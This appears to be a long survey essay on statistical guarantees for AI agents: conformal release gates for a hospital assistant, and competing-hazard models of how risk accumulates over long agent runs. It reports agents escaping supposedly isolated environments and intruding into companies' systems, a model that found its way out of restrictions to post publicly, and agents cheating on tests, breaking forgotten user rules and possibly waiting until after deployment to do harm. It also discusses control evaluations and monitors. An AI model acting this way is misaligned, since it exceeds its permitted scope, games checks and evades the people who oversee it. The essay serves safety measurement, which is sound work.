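| 20% | 56% | 38% | 47% |

CURA is at a slight disadvantage because only its figures come from runs held out of the calibration. But with 71 failures, its lead at the 10% limit is about five runs. A plain step counter does surprisingly well because failing runs were 2.4 times as long as successful ones. Kumar and colleagues did not compare CURA with a single threshold on the same six measurements, so the case for accumulating them rests mostly on the argument above.

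Stopping early saved more here than on MATH. With the threshold set for about 10% false alarms on the recorded runs, stopping at the alarm saved 28% of the tokens, but the share of tasks solved fell from 80.3% to 72.3%. Handing flagged runs to a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, instead of stopping them raised the share solved to 84.5%, but required using the stronger model on about a quarter of the tasks.

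The false-alarm rate at the same threshold tripled when a stronger model did the planning, so each new version of an agent would need its own successful runs to calibrate the threshold.

The test also needs time to accumulate evidence, and some failing runs end too soon. At the 10% limit, CURA caught 17 of 28 failures in tasks that spanned several applications, where the agent tended to struggle for a long time. It caught two of nine in the browser and none of the five in the word processor and media player. Most of the runs it missed were short and looked normal until the agent wrongly announced that it had finished. Kumar and colleagues recommend a separate check of that final claim.

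## A hospital assistant certified throughout its deployment

A threshold calibrated on one version of an agent may not suit the next, as CURA's false alarms showed. A system in service for months goes through many versions, so its operator needs a limit that still holds after each update. Khosravi and Huo (2026) design a gate for this situation in *Conformal Selective Acting* and use an imagined hospital to explain why it is needed.

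The hospital runs a language model on its own machines to answer clinical questions, and retrains it weekly on its own cases. Under its contract, at most 5% of released answers may fail a rule-based check of dosages, contraindications and guideline citations. The limit applies to this hospital alone and at all times, so good results elsewhere or later in the quarter can't offset a bad week. The unit is a single answer, which the gate releases or withholds.

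### Four kinds of guarantee

Khosravi and Huo sort earlier methods by when their guarantees hold. For the hospital, the differences are large:

| Guarantee | What it promises | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed horizon | A threshold calibrated once keeps failures within 5%, with high confidence, while model and questions stay the same | The first weekly update ends the promise |
| Long-run average | Failures average about 5% over a long period | A terrible month, offset by good ones |
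| Valid at each single time | The answer at any one moment has at most a 5% chance of failing, averaged over possible deployments | Five hospitals in 100 get only bad answers and the rest get none |
| Valid at all times on this stream | With high confidence, this hospital stays within the limit throughout | A small share of hospitals still exceed it |

*Adaptive conformal inference*, from Gibbs and Candes (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, provides the long-run average. It keeps a setting between roughly 0 and 1, where higher is more permissive, and adjusts it after every prediction:

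new setting = old setting + γ(α − error)

Here error is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one. With α = 5% and γ = 0.01, an error lowers the setting by 0.0095 and a correct prediction raises it by 0.0005, so 19 correct predictions offset one error. If the setting falls below zero, the method becomes so cautious that it can't be wrong, and errors stop until the setting recovers. This keeps the average error rate near 5% for any data, even data an adversary picks. If the setting starts at 5%, the average error rate is within 9.6 percentage points of the target after 1,000 predictions and within about 1 point after 10,000.

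But the errors can cluster. A long run of correct predictions can push the setting close to 1, and it then takes about 100 errors in a row to bring it back to zero. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) therefore calls this a weaker guarantee than the usual one. The weaker guarantee is no use to a hospital that is in breach of contract after the first bad week.

### A stake for each threshold

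Khosravi and Huo aim for the last row of the table. Their model answers each question five times and proposes the most common answer. The score measures how much the five answers disagree and is adjusted using past cases. The gate chooses among 15 candidate thresholds for this score.

Each threshold has its own e-process. E-valuator used one to stop a single failing run, whereas these span thousands of answers and collect evidence that a threshold is safe. The hypothesis to reject is that at least 5% of the answers the threshold would release are failures. When an answer's score is within the threshold, the stake is multiplied by 1 + λ(α − failure), where λ is the size of the bet. This is the same kind of factor as in Farzaneh and Simeone's e-process. With α = 5% and λ = 0.5, a pass multiplies the stake by 1.025 and a failure by 0.525. Answers outside the threshold leave the stake unchanged,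 so the test concerns only the failure rate among released answers, as the contract requires.

The method tests fifteen thresholds, so it has fifteen chances to certify an unsafe one. It therefore divides the permitted error probability δ among them and reserves some for later restarts. With δ = 5%, a stake has to reach about 490 instead of 20 to certify its threshold. The gate uses the most permissive certified threshold. If the stakes are 2,100 for requiring all five attempts to agree, 640 for at least four, and 3 for at least three, the gate releases an answer when at least four agree. It withholds every answer until a threshold is certified.

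Reaching 490 takes about 2,240 passes in a row at a 5% limit. The method sets λ from the record so far, and even a record without failures gives a λ of only 0.055, so each pass raises the stake by 0.28%. The hospital can shorten the wait by starting the stakes with answers it checked before deployment.

### What the theorem promises

The main theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ and at all times at once, the share of failures among the N answers released so far is at most

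α + c₁ √((log(1/δ) + log log(eN + e)) / N) + a smaller term

provided that the thresholds stay safe after certification. For N = 1,000 and δ = 5%, the square root is 7.1 percentage points. The theorem doesn't state the constant c₁, but putting these numbers through the steps of the proof gives a total slack of about 6.2 points. A hospital with a 5% contract thus gets a guarantee of roughly 11%, with 90% confidence.

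If any of the first 19 released answers fails, the running share of failures is above 5% at that moment. This has a 32% chance of happening even if the true failure rate is 2%. A gate that sometimes makes mistakes therefore can't be guaranteed to meet the contract at every moment. A sensible contract would limit the underlying failure rate, or start checking the running share only after a few hundred answers.

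A second theorem limits the expected wait for certification. It depends on the *safety margin*, which is the share of questions a threshold would release times the gap between its failure rate and the limit. A threshold that releases everything and fails 3% of the time has a margin of 0.02. The bound is

4(log(1/δ_q) + 1) / margin²

where 1/δ_q is the level the stake must reach. For a margin of 0.02, this comes to about 72,000 questions, or nearly two years at 100 a day.

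The real wait should be shorter. By my calculation, the method's own bets would need about 14,000 questions in this example, while a fixed bet of 0.42, which the rules permit, would need about 1,300. Khosravi and Huo call their certification time "rate-optimal" because the wait under any test must grow at least as fast as the inverse square of the margin. Rate-optimality doesn't determine the constant factor, and at a 5% limit a bolder bet would cut the wait about tenfold.

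### The experiments

Khosravi and Huo ran three sets of tests. The first used eight benchmarks of medical, legal, financial, scientific and mathematical questions, with six limits each and ten random orders. For the second, they rearranged two of the benchmarks, for example by putting easy questions before hard ones. For the third, they retrained models after every 100 test questions, which produced 10,300 new answers across five combinations of model and benchmark.

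| Test | Limits | Streams over the limit | Settings with nothing released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight benchmarks | 5–30% | 0 of 480 | 15 of 48 |
| Shifted order | 5–20% | 0 of 160 | 9 of 16 |
| Live updates | 15–40% | 0 of 100 | 0 of 5 |

Adaptive conformal inference exceeded the limit in 135 of the 160 shifted streams, though it doesn't guarantee staying within the limit at every moment. Ordinary conformal risk control exceeded it in 36.

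The gate had zero violations partly because it released nothing in about a third of the benchmark settings and more than half of the shifted ones. Khosravi and Huo regard this as correct behaviour when no threshold is safe, which is reasonable, but the hospital learns little from it about how well the gate works. At the hospital's 5% limit, the gate released answers on only one of the eight benchmarks, the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, where the model failed on just 5.0% of questions without any gate.

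The tests also counted violations only after the first 500 released answers, so they ignored any early cluster of failures, which the hospital's contract was supposed to forbid. In one live test, on mathematics with a 40% limit, a violation counted only if the running failure rate exceeded the limit plus the theorem's slack. The rate reached 57.7% after the first 500 releases, but the table records no violation.

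The streams were long because they repeated questions. Each benchmark stream made 30 shuffled passes over the same items, so a MedQA stream of 30,540 questions contained only 1,018 distinct medical exam questions. In the live tests, the researchers recorded the answers once and replayed them in five shuffled passes. Shuffling mixes answers from early and late model versions, which removes much of the drift that live updates were meant to introduce.

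The live test most like the hospital case used the medical model Med42-8B on questions from Spanish health licensing exams. With the error limit set at 30%, the gate released 90.9% of answers, and 27.2% of those were wrong. Without a gate, the model was wrong 28.5% of the time, which was already within the limit. At limits of 20% and 25%, the gate released no answers.

### What the updates must not do

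The guarantee still holds if the model changes, but the hospital has to choose the model and the scorer before it sees the next answer's outcome. The guarantee also requires that stricter thresholds have failure rates no higher than those of looser ones.

The hardest condition to meet is that the most permissive safe threshold never moves down. In the basic version of the method, a certificate is permanent. If the model is certified in March and an April update makes it worse, the gate keeps using the March threshold. This is a realistic worry, because in the live mathematics test the estimated safe threshold fell three times over eight rounds of training.

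An update can also do damage that average accuracy doesn't reveal. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, fine-tuned a model on medical questions and then tested it on other subjects. Its accuracy on those subjects rose by 1.1 percentage points, but 7.7% of its answers switched between right and wrong. They propose a check that needs no labels. Before training, the developer declares which questions the update should affect. Afterwards, the old and new models both answer incoming questions, and an anytime-valid test bounds how often they disagree outside the declared area.

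With suitable training, updates passed this test at a 5% limit after a few hundred to a few thousand questions. This could help the hospital detect a bad update early, but 5% disagreement could still let the failure rate rise from 4% to 9%. The method also works only for outputs like multiple-choice answers. In open-ended chat, even without an update, processing the same questions in different batches changed the substance of 11% to 21% of the model's responses, and no update passed.

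One version of Khosravi and Huo's gate discards all certificates on a schedule, and they recommend restarting every 1,000 to 2,000 questions when changes are moderate. But at a 5% limit with δ = 5%, even a model that makes no errors needs about 2,240 questions to earn a certificate, so the gate would restart before it could release anything.

### When the checker runs

The algorithm decides whether to release an answer before running the checker on it. It also checks withheld answers, because they provide the evidence for more permissive thresholds. But if the hospital's rule-based check takes a fraction of a second, the hospital could run it first and withhold every answer that fails. No released answer would then fail the check, so the hospital would need neither e-processes nor a threshold.

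The method makes more sense when the check is slow or expensive, such as a pharmacist reviewing answers overnight. Khosravi and Huo's version for this case checks a random share of answers. In a test with a 40% limit, the gate certified its first threshold after an average of 70 questions when it checked every answer, and after 705 when it checked one in ten. The number of runs that exceeded the limit at some point rose from one to six out of 20. These overshoots are within the theorem's slack but would breach the hospital's contract.

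Like the harm ledger, the checker limits what the guarantee covers. For example, an answer that gives the correct dose for a wrong diagnosis passes a dosage check.

### A growing calibration set

If the hospital stopped updating the model, it could use a simpler method and recalculate the threshold after each reviewed answer. But even the high-probability guarantee covers only one calibration set. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) proves that anyone who keeps recalculating will almost surely exceed the limit again and again.

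Hultberg and colleagues fix this by subtracting a correction from the limit, large enough to cover every size of calibration set at once. For a 5% limit at 95% confidence, their formula gives:

| Reviewed cases | Correction | Highest failure rate allowed in these cases |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 138 | more than 5 points | none, so nothing is released |
| 1,000 | 2.5 points | 2.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.9 points | 4.1% |

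A comparable guarantee for a fixed set of 1,000 cases needs a correction of 2.1 points, so allowing recalculation adds only 0.4 points. This larger correction shrinks in proportion to √(log log n / n), and Hultberg and colleagues prove that no correction that shrinks faster would work.

As with CORA, the limit applies to released failures as a share of all questions, not of released answers. The method also requires independent cases from one unchanging source, a condition that weekly updates violate. It can handle a change in the mix of cases between calibration and use if the hospital knows exactly how much more or less likely each case has become, but a hospital would rarely know this.

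### Limiting the update itself

Prinster and colleagues approach the problem from the other side and limit how much of an update takes effect. Their *conformal policy control* starts with an old model that is known to meet the limit. It caps the new model's probability for each answer at β times the old model's probability, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%. With β = 2, the result for one question might be:

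| Answer | Old model | New model | After the cap | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 30% | 30% | 48% |
| B | 19% | 30% | 30% | 48% |
| C | 1% | 40% | 2% | 3% |

The new model can still give B much more often than the old one did, but it can't start giving C often, because the old model almost never gave C and there is hardly any evidence about it. To choose β, the method starts with a tight cap and loosens it until the harm estimated from the old model's reweighted outcomes would exceed the limit.

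The guarantee holds on average over calibration sets and questions, so it belongs with the weaker guarantees in the earlier table. It also has a slack that depends on how much the cap changes when one calibration case is replaced. With a 5% limit and an average change of 2%, the slack is 1.9 percentage points.

In a test on artificial sequence-design problems, more than 80% of an uncontrolled model's proposals soon broke the rules. Conformal policy control kept this share near the chosen limit, and moderate limits slightly improved the designs, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. Prinster and colleagues also report a medical question-answering test, but it used their related method for filtering out false claims and did not restrict a model update.

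The hospital's main obstacle is finding a safe starting model. Med42-8B failed on 28.7% of the MedQA questions in the live test, so it could not serve as the safe model for a 5% limit. The hospital could start with a model that refers most questions to a doctor, then loosen the cap. The questions would also have to stay similar.

### Testers who choose their cases

An average failure rate can hide a weak spot, and random sampling is a slow way to find one. Testers usually look where they expect trouble, follow up on what they find, and stop when they have seen enough. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) shows how to draw valid conclusions from such a search.

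The method tests the claim that the system performs well enough in every group that makes up at least, say, 5% of cases. Suppose the hospital requires a 95% pass rate in every such group, and the tester bets that the pass rate in the chosen group is only 75%. Each failure multiplies the stake by 0.25/0.05 = 5, and each pass multiplies it by 0.75/0.95 ≈ 0.79. Two failures in a row raise a starting stake of 1 to 25, enough to reject the claim at the 5% level. The tester can switch from heart patients to children after any answer, as long as each case is a random draw from the group chosen for it.

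Passing the system is harder. The tester first commits to a search budget of m cases, and Zhou, Vossler and colleagues prove that no valid test can usefully declare a pass before all m have been tested, because a later case might still expose a problem. A pass means only that this tester's strategy did not find a weak group. It is evidence that there is no weak group only if the strategy would eventually find one if it existed. In the experiments, testers with fixed sampling plans often passed systems that had a real weakness.

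In one experiment, a language model extracted social circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from 81 clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, above the required 83%, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. An automated tester without access to the categories still learned to focus on the weak ones. In another experiment, a tester given the location of the weakness could prove it with 15 to 25 cases.

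An audit like this can't certify the contract's 5% average, because the tester looks for difficult cases. But the hospital could use it to find out whether an update has created a weak spot, with dozens of reviews instead of thousands.

### When each item is a whole run

Suppose the assistant arranges patients' discharges instead of answering questions. It reads the record, orders medicines, books a follow-up appointment and writes to the family doctor. The stream now consists of runs, and a run fails if any of these steps harms the patient. The mathematics can stay the same because each run can count as one item with one loss, but the hospital gets far fewer items.

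With 20 discharges a day, the earlier example with a margin of 0.02 would take about two months with the well-chosen bet and nearly two years with the method's own bets. The theorem's upper bound would be almost ten years. Someone must also read each whole run to label it, and some harms, such as a missed follow-up, appear only weeks later. By then the hospital has updated the model several times, so the evidence is about versions it no longer uses.

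Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026) partly address the problem of slow labels in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*. Their system reviews a random sample of recent cases and computes an upper limit on the current failure rate that remains valid over repeated checks. If this limit exceeds the target, the system hands over to people and may return to an earlier model or retrain. They tested it on image classification and synthetic data, where labels are much easier to get than reviews of agent runs. Even a single check against a 5% target would again need about 59 runs without a failure, or three days of discharges if staff review every one.

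Conformal policy control also gets harder with long runs, because the probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of everything the agent writes. If an update makes each of 200 words just 5% more likely, the whole text becomes about 17,000 times as likely. A cap of 2 on that ratio would then block most of the update.

The hospital can check a single answer it withheld, but a discharge that the gate stopped halfway has no outcome to check. Khosravi and Huo note that their gate can't certify a more permissive threshold if it checks only what it releases. It releases nothing at the start, so it would never get any evidence. The hospital would have to let some runs that the gate would otherwise stop finish under supervision, but a supervisor who steps in to prevent harm changes the outcome that the label is supposed to record.

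## How evaluations of agent control count risk over long runs

The hospital learns from its own reviewed runs, including harmful ones. A developer can't gather evidence that way if the possible harm is an agent breaking into another company's computers, so it has to test its safeguards beforehand. A *control evaluation* tests whether those safeguards would prevent harm even if the agent tried to cause it. The result is usually the share of runs that end in harm at a fixed run length and amount of human review. Other safety evaluations let the agent behave as it normally would and count how often it oversteps its limits.

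Both kinds typically produce one percentage, such as harm in 2% of runs of 50 steps, which is a poor guide to the risk in runs of 500 steps. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) models how the risk builds up during a run. It then audits 22 incidents and 102 evaluations, published from January 2025 to September 2026, to see whether they provide the information needed to use this model.

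### Three ways for a run to end

In Bouke's model, the agent makes one attempt after another at its task. An attempt might be a single step or a longer effort, as long as the evaluator fixes the unit in advance. Each attempt either ends the run in one of three ways or lets it go on:

- **Completion:** the agent finishes the task within its permissions.
- **Safe stop:** the agent declares the task impossible or hands over to a person, and does nothing more.
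- **Scope escape:** an action has an effect outside what the operator allowed.

If the agent tries to overstep its limits and the environment blocks it, the run continues.

The *hazard* of an ending is the probability that it happens at a given attempt, if the run has lasted until then. These are *competing hazards*, because a run that has ended in one way can no longer end in another. Let e, g and s be the hazards of escape, safe stop and completion, let h be their sum, and suppose that all of them stay constant. To escape at attempt t, a run has to survive the first t − 1 attempts, which has probability (1 − h)^(t−1), and then escape. Adding this up over the first K attempts gives a geometric series:

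probability of escape = e + e(1 − h) + … + e(1 − h)^(K−1) = (e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K]

The bracket never exceeds 1, so the probability of escape never exceeds e/h, however long the run. If the run budget ε is below e/h, solving for K gives the largest number of attempts that stays within it:

K ≤ ln(1 − εh/e) / ln(1 − h)

Suppose each attempt has a hazard of 0.001 for escape, 0.01 for a safe stop and 0.03 for completion. With a risk budget of 1% for the whole run, the formula gives 12.6, so the agent may make 12 attempts. The risk is 0.96% after 12 attempts and 1.02% after 13. The union bound would allow only 10, because it doesn't account for runs that have already ended.

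The next table keeps the escape hazard at 0.001 and varies the other two:

| Task and agent | Attempts allowed at 1% | Escape within 100 attempts | Escape eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable, agent sometimes stops | 12 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Solvable, agent never stops | 11 | 3.1% | 3.2% |
| Impossible, agent sometimes stops | 10 | 6.1% | 9.1% |
| Impossible, agent never stops | 10 | 9.5% | 100% |

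An agent's willingness to stop hardly changes how many attempts fit within the 1% budget, because few runs end before the budget is used up. It matters far more in long runs, especially on impossible tasks. An evaluation that gives every agent ten attempts would put the risk at about 1% in all four rows.

### A hundred runs at once

If 100 independent runs each have a 1% chance of escape, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. If the runs aren't independent, that chance can be anywhere from 1% to 100%. Runs that use the same model in the same environment may well fail together, even if the agents can't communicate.

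Splitting work among many short runs can also be riskier than giving one run more attempts. With the hazards from the first row of the table, a single run allowed 1,200 attempts has a 2.4% chance of escape, because it will almost certainly finish or stop long before the limit. A hundred independent runs allowed 12 attempts each have a 62% chance of at least one escape, because the other agents keep going when one finishes.

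Agents that share what they find could finish sooner, or they could spread a way around a restriction. Bouke therefore proposes comparing groups with and without sharing at the same total number of attempts, instead of assuming that sharing only adds attempts.

### The agent and its environment

Bouke splits the escape hazard into two factors, e = a × b. The agent's *disposition* a is the probability that it tries something outside its scope on a given attempt. The environment's *yield* b is the probability that such a try takes effect.

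Suppose one agent oversteps in 80% of runs and its environment lets 5% of these actions through, while another oversteps in 4% of runs and its environment lets everything through. Both agents escape in 4% of runs in their evaluations. In an environment that blocks nothing, the first will escape 20 times as often as the second.

Few published results separate how often agents attempt prohibited actions from how often those attempts succeed. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, which Bouke cites, a model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and carried them out in 41%. In another evaluation, 23 of 25 runs included an attempt, but only three had an effect. The agents look similarly inclined to try, but among runs with an attempt, the share that succeeded differs by a factor of about four. These rates are for whole runs, so they don't show how likely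 an agent is to make any one attempt or how likely that attempt is to succeed.

The two factors also depend on each other. An agent that is blocked may give up or look for another route, so changing the environment also changes the agent's disposition. a × b therefore describes one agent in one setting, and neither factor is a fixed property of the agent or the environment.

Both factors were high in the 22 incidents. Only one happened during ordinary use. Twelve took place during evaluations and six during internal tests, and in the other three an agent reached public services from a training or evaluation environment. In 20 of the 22, an action had an effect outside the permitted scope. In 19, an environment that was supposed to be isolated had an open route to the internet.

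Those shares can't be used to estimate how often environments fail. Developers are much more likely to report an escape than an attempt that the environment blocked, so b will look high in almost any collection of incidents. The reports also omit the number of earlier attempts, so a is unknown.

The agents' behaviour when they could not get further is more informative. Six incidents involved tasks that the agent couldn't complete within its permissions. The agent reportedly carried on instead of stopping in 13 of the 22 incidents, and five reports have no information on this. Google's Gemini stopped in all three of its intrusions once it identified the target as a real company's system. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, but the command failed because of a misconfiguration, and the agent tried to give up seven more times. Anyone who looked only at how that run ended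 would have concluded that the agent never tried to stop.

The largest incident is also weak evidence about impossible tasks. OpenAI's agents intruded into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and discussed their work on an improvised message board. No model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. A never-solved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700, since (0.93/198)/(0.07/700) ≈ 47.

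The agents may have spent far more attempts on tasks they couldn't solve, and each attempt was another occasion to look for help, so each attempt at an impossible task was not necessarily 47 times as dangerous. The last row of the hazard table works the same way, with a constant escape hazard and no other way for the run to end.

### What 102 evaluations record

Most evaluations record harm or cheating but leave out the other endings. Bouke's counts are:

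| What the evaluation records or publishes | Evaluations out of 102 |
|---|---|
| Effects outside the scope, or violations of the task's specification | 87 |
| Safe stopping as an outcome in its own right | 26 |
| Both of the above | 20 |
| Blocked attempts separately from successful ones, at least in part | 23 |
| Step-by-step records of the runs, at least in part | 26 |
| Everything needed to estimate the competing hazards | 0 |

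Another 79 evaluations did not separate runs that used up their attempts from runs that failed, which makes the results of longer runs harder to predict. Suppose an evaluator limits 1,000 runs to 20 attempts each and reports 400 completions, 10 escapes and 590 failures. If all 590 agents had stopped and handed over to a person, the escape rate would stay at 1% under a higher limit. If the limit had cut off all 590, each could still escape later, and the rate could rise as high as 60%.

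With complete records, evaluators can estimate the probability of escape without assuming constant hazards. For each attempt, they divide the number of escapes by the number of runs still going to get the escape hazard, and do the same for completions and safe stops. A run that reaches the limit drops out of the count at that point, with its ending unknown. They then multiply the chance of lasting until each attempt by the escape hazard at that attempt, and add up the results. This is the *Aalen–Johansen estimator*, which statisticians have long used where people can die of several causes.

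The audit's counts are approximate. Bouke counted the difference between a failure and an exhausted limit as missing whenever a paper did not mention it, so some of the 79 teams may have the data. A second coder checked a sample of 30 evaluations and agreed with Bouke on the unit of an attempt only half the time. Bouke then rechecked 50 evaluations using their original sources. Counting every ambiguous case in the evaluations' favour raises the number that record safe stopping from 26 to 38, which is still well under half, and leaves the count of zero unchanged.

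Bouke also designed the model that determines what counts as missing. An evaluation doesn't have to record everything in this list to be good for finding out whether an agent ever cheats. The omissions become a problem when someone uses the evaluation's percentage to decide how long an agent may run.

Safe stopping should have its own column because developers can change it. *ImpossibleBench* gives agents programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Letting GPT-5 flag a task for a person reduced its cheating rate from 54% to 9% in one set of tasks. But the evaluation didn't record how often the model used that option, so the drop could have come from agents stopping before they cheated, or from the option making them less likely to cheat even when they didn't use it.

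### From one run length to another

Even when an agent's chance of escaping on each attempt (its escape hazard) is constant, the escape rate measured at one run limit may not hold at another. For example, one agent might have an escape hazard of 0.1% and never stop or finish the task. Another might have an escape hazard of 0.31%, but its runs end at 30% of attempts, nearly always because it finishes the task. Both escape in 1.0% of runs limited to ten attempts, so those escape rates alone can't distinguish them. With a limit of 100 attempts, the first escapes in 9.5% of runs and the second still in 1.0%.

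Real hazards also change as a run goes on. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a long-running model that researchers told to post its results only to an internal chat, although the instructions of the public benchmark it was working on called for a public post. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and then made the public post. Earlier models had given up on posting. A half-hour test would have recorded no escape by the new model or the earlier ones.

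OpenAI paused internal use of the model after this and other failures that its existing evaluations had missed. In another case, each action looked acceptable by itself, but together they bypassed a restriction. The company now recommends testing agents on runs as long as those in actual use. It also added a monitor that reads the whole run and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and its reviewers judged the missed ones to be of low severity. This is only a rough test, because a replayed run can go differently from the original.

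An agent may also behave differently if it knows its limit. It might work patiently with 12 attempts left but take a shortcut with one left. The results would still be valid for the limit tested but would not predict what happens under a limit of 100. Of the 102 evaluations in the audit, 90 do not state whether the agent knows its limit. The evaluations also measure limits in 17 different units, from a tool call to a minute of running time, so "2% at a limit of 50" can describe very different amounts of work.

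The hardest case is an agent that chooses when to do harm. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) warns that an agent could behave harmlessly until a date after its deployment. Its hazard would be zero throughout testing and high afterwards, so old and new runs would no longer be exchangeable and the constant-hazard formula would be meaningless. More test runs would not help, because they would all take place before that date. A control evaluation assumes that the agent will try to do harm, so it does not rely on the agent's good behaviour, but its result depends on how well the testers imitate a capable agent that is trying to do harm.

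### Rules that the agent forgets

Hazards can rise without any bad intent. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies users who give an agent a rule and assume it still applies much later. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to clean up an inbox but to get approval before deleting any email. The agent complies at first. After a long stretch of unrelated conversation, the user asks it to continue with the inbox, and it starts deleting emails without asking.

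Shen and colleagues' benchmark has 103 scenarios, each in four versions, with a short or long history and with or without a reminder of the rule. GPT-5.5 completed the task but broke the rule in 12.4% of runs with a long history and no reminder, compared with 1.0% in the other three versions. Shen and colleagues count a case as forgetting only if the same model followed the rule in the matching run with a reminder. By that measure, the forgetting rate was 11.5% for GPT-5.5, between 6.8% and 9.1% for four other large models, and 27.8% for the small Qwen3.5-4B.

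When software shortens an agent's history to save space, it can drop the limits on what the agent may do. *The Missing Boundary*, a paper included in Bouke's collection of results, reports that agents overstepped those limits in 87% of the runs where the software had dropped them.

Shen and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the risk. Suppose that at each opportunity, an agent that has followed the rule so far has at least probability ε of breaking it. Over n opportunities, the probability of at least one violation is then at least 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 1% and 100 opportunities, the bound is 63%. The opportunities don't have to be independent, because ε bounds the risk given what has happened so far. An average risk of 1% per step would not guarantee the same bound, since the violations could cluster in a few runs.

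The paper also shows that a violation becomes certain in the long run unless the hazards shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. Hazards of 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on add up to 2%, so the total risk can stay below 2% forever. Hazards of 1%, 1/2%, 1/3%, 1/4% and so on have no finite sum, so a violation will eventually occur, although the risk takes about 10³⁰ opportunities to reach 50%. The proof does not include completion or safe stops, which in Bouke's model can end a run before a violation happens.

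The benchmark compares two history lengths and does not estimate a hazard for each opportunity, so it can't show where on this range a real agent falls. Its results do suggest a low-overhead remedy: storing the user's rules, restating them when they apply and checking actions against them. With this remedy, GPT-5.5 had no cases of forgetting in 103 scenarios, which is still compatible with a true rate of almost 3%.

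### The limit of harm-free runs

If each run has a 1% chance of harm, the chance that 300 independent runs all finish without harm is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. An evaluator who sees 300 harmless runs can therefore say with 95% confidence that the harm rate is below about 1%. At a 1% rate, 10,000 runs would include about 100 harmful ones. To lower that bound to one harmful run in 10,000, the evaluator would need about 30,000 runs without harm.

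The bound also applies only to the tested length. If all 300 runs lasted 12 attempts, they contain 3,600 attempts without an escape. Assuming the risk is the same on every attempt, it is below about 0.083% per attempt, which allows an escape risk of up to 8% over 100 attempts. Without that assumption, the 300 runs put no limit on the risk after attempt 12.

A "clean" run is one in which nobody found any harm. In one incident in Bouke's audit, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government statistics portal on 18 June 2026, and the company did not detect it until 11 August. If reviewers notice only half of all harmful runs, 300 apparently clean runs show only that the harm rate is below about 2%. Control evaluations should therefore report the amount of review along with the length of the run.

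### Searching for unsafe runs

*Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2026) searches for rare harm instead of testing runs at random. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so a tester with access to these probabilities can follow several continuations of the same run. The paper's method, BOA, explores the tree of continuations a few words at a time. Once a branch is deep enough, BOA gives it priority if it looks unsafe. When the agent calls a tool, the search obtains the tool's response and continues from there.

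The search covers runs above a minimum likelihood. Any particular long run is extremely improbable, so the minimum is a chosen fraction of the likelihood of a typical run of the same length. The *safety score* is the safe runs' share of the total probability of all runs above the minimum. If those runs have a total probability of 40%, and the unsafe ones account for 4 percentage points, the score is 36/40, or 0.90.

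Lin and colleagues tested four open models on 72 prompts from Agent-SafetyBench. The usual evaluation runs each prompt once and always picks the most likely next word. On prompts that all four models had passed in that evaluation, Llama-3.1-70B averaged a safety score of 0.88 under the search, which found unsafe runs that the single run had missed. The search took two to six minutes per prompt.

That helps find a specific failure to fix, but the score does not measure how often harm occurs in real use. In its experiments, the paper describes the score as the fraction of explored runs that were safe, and the search deliberately explores unsafe branches. The paper also compares BOA only with one run per prompt. For most models, BOA used about as many words as 10 to 20 ordinary runs, and randomly sampling that many runs might have found many of the same failures.

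An exhaustive search would prove more, since it could show that no run above the minimum likelihood is unsafe. It would still leave out runs below the minimum, which are individually improbable but so numerous in a long task that together they may account for most of the probability.

### Capping autonomous work

Osogami proposes limiting the risk of long runs by regulating how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. In the simplest version, an agent may take T consecutive actions only once there is good evidence that sequences of T − 1 actions have very low risk. The number of actions is easier to observe than the state of the world, and limiting it also covers agents whose abilities come from thinking longer rather than from more training.

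Extending the cap one action at a time adds small risks that accumulate. If every extension adds 0.1 percentage points, 100 extensions add ten points. Each extension also takes many runs to test. In the first hazard example, going from 12 to 13 attempts adds 0.06 points, and confirming that the extra risk is no larger than that would take about 5,000 clean runs. An agent that waits until action 1,000 to cause harm would pass every earlier extension.

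A cap also leaves work unfinished. In the same example, 29% of runs complete the task within 12 attempts and 10% stop safely. The cap ends about 60% of runs while they are still going. Without a cap, 73% would eventually complete the task and 2.4% would escape.

Someone could then restart the unfinished runs, which would undo much of the benefit unless the count continued across restarts. Osogami recognises a similar problem with parallel runs, where having more copies of an agent work on a task makes it more likely that one of them finds a loophole. A cap on run length would therefore also require a cap on the number of runs. The remaining-budget rules for shared workflows address this by counting risk instead of actions, though they need trustworthy risk estimates.

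### How long runs enter reports on new models

Evaluators of new models already use long tasks, but mainly to measure ability. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that the model completes half the time. In June, METR (2026) found that its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated cheating, which it defined as exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

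Risk estimates need a separate category for runs in which the agent takes a forbidden shortcut. An automatic grader may mark such a run as a success. Counting it as a success makes the model appear more capable, while counting it as a failure groups an agent that broke the rules with agents that followed them but couldn't solve the task. The merged categories in Bouke's audit cause the same problem.

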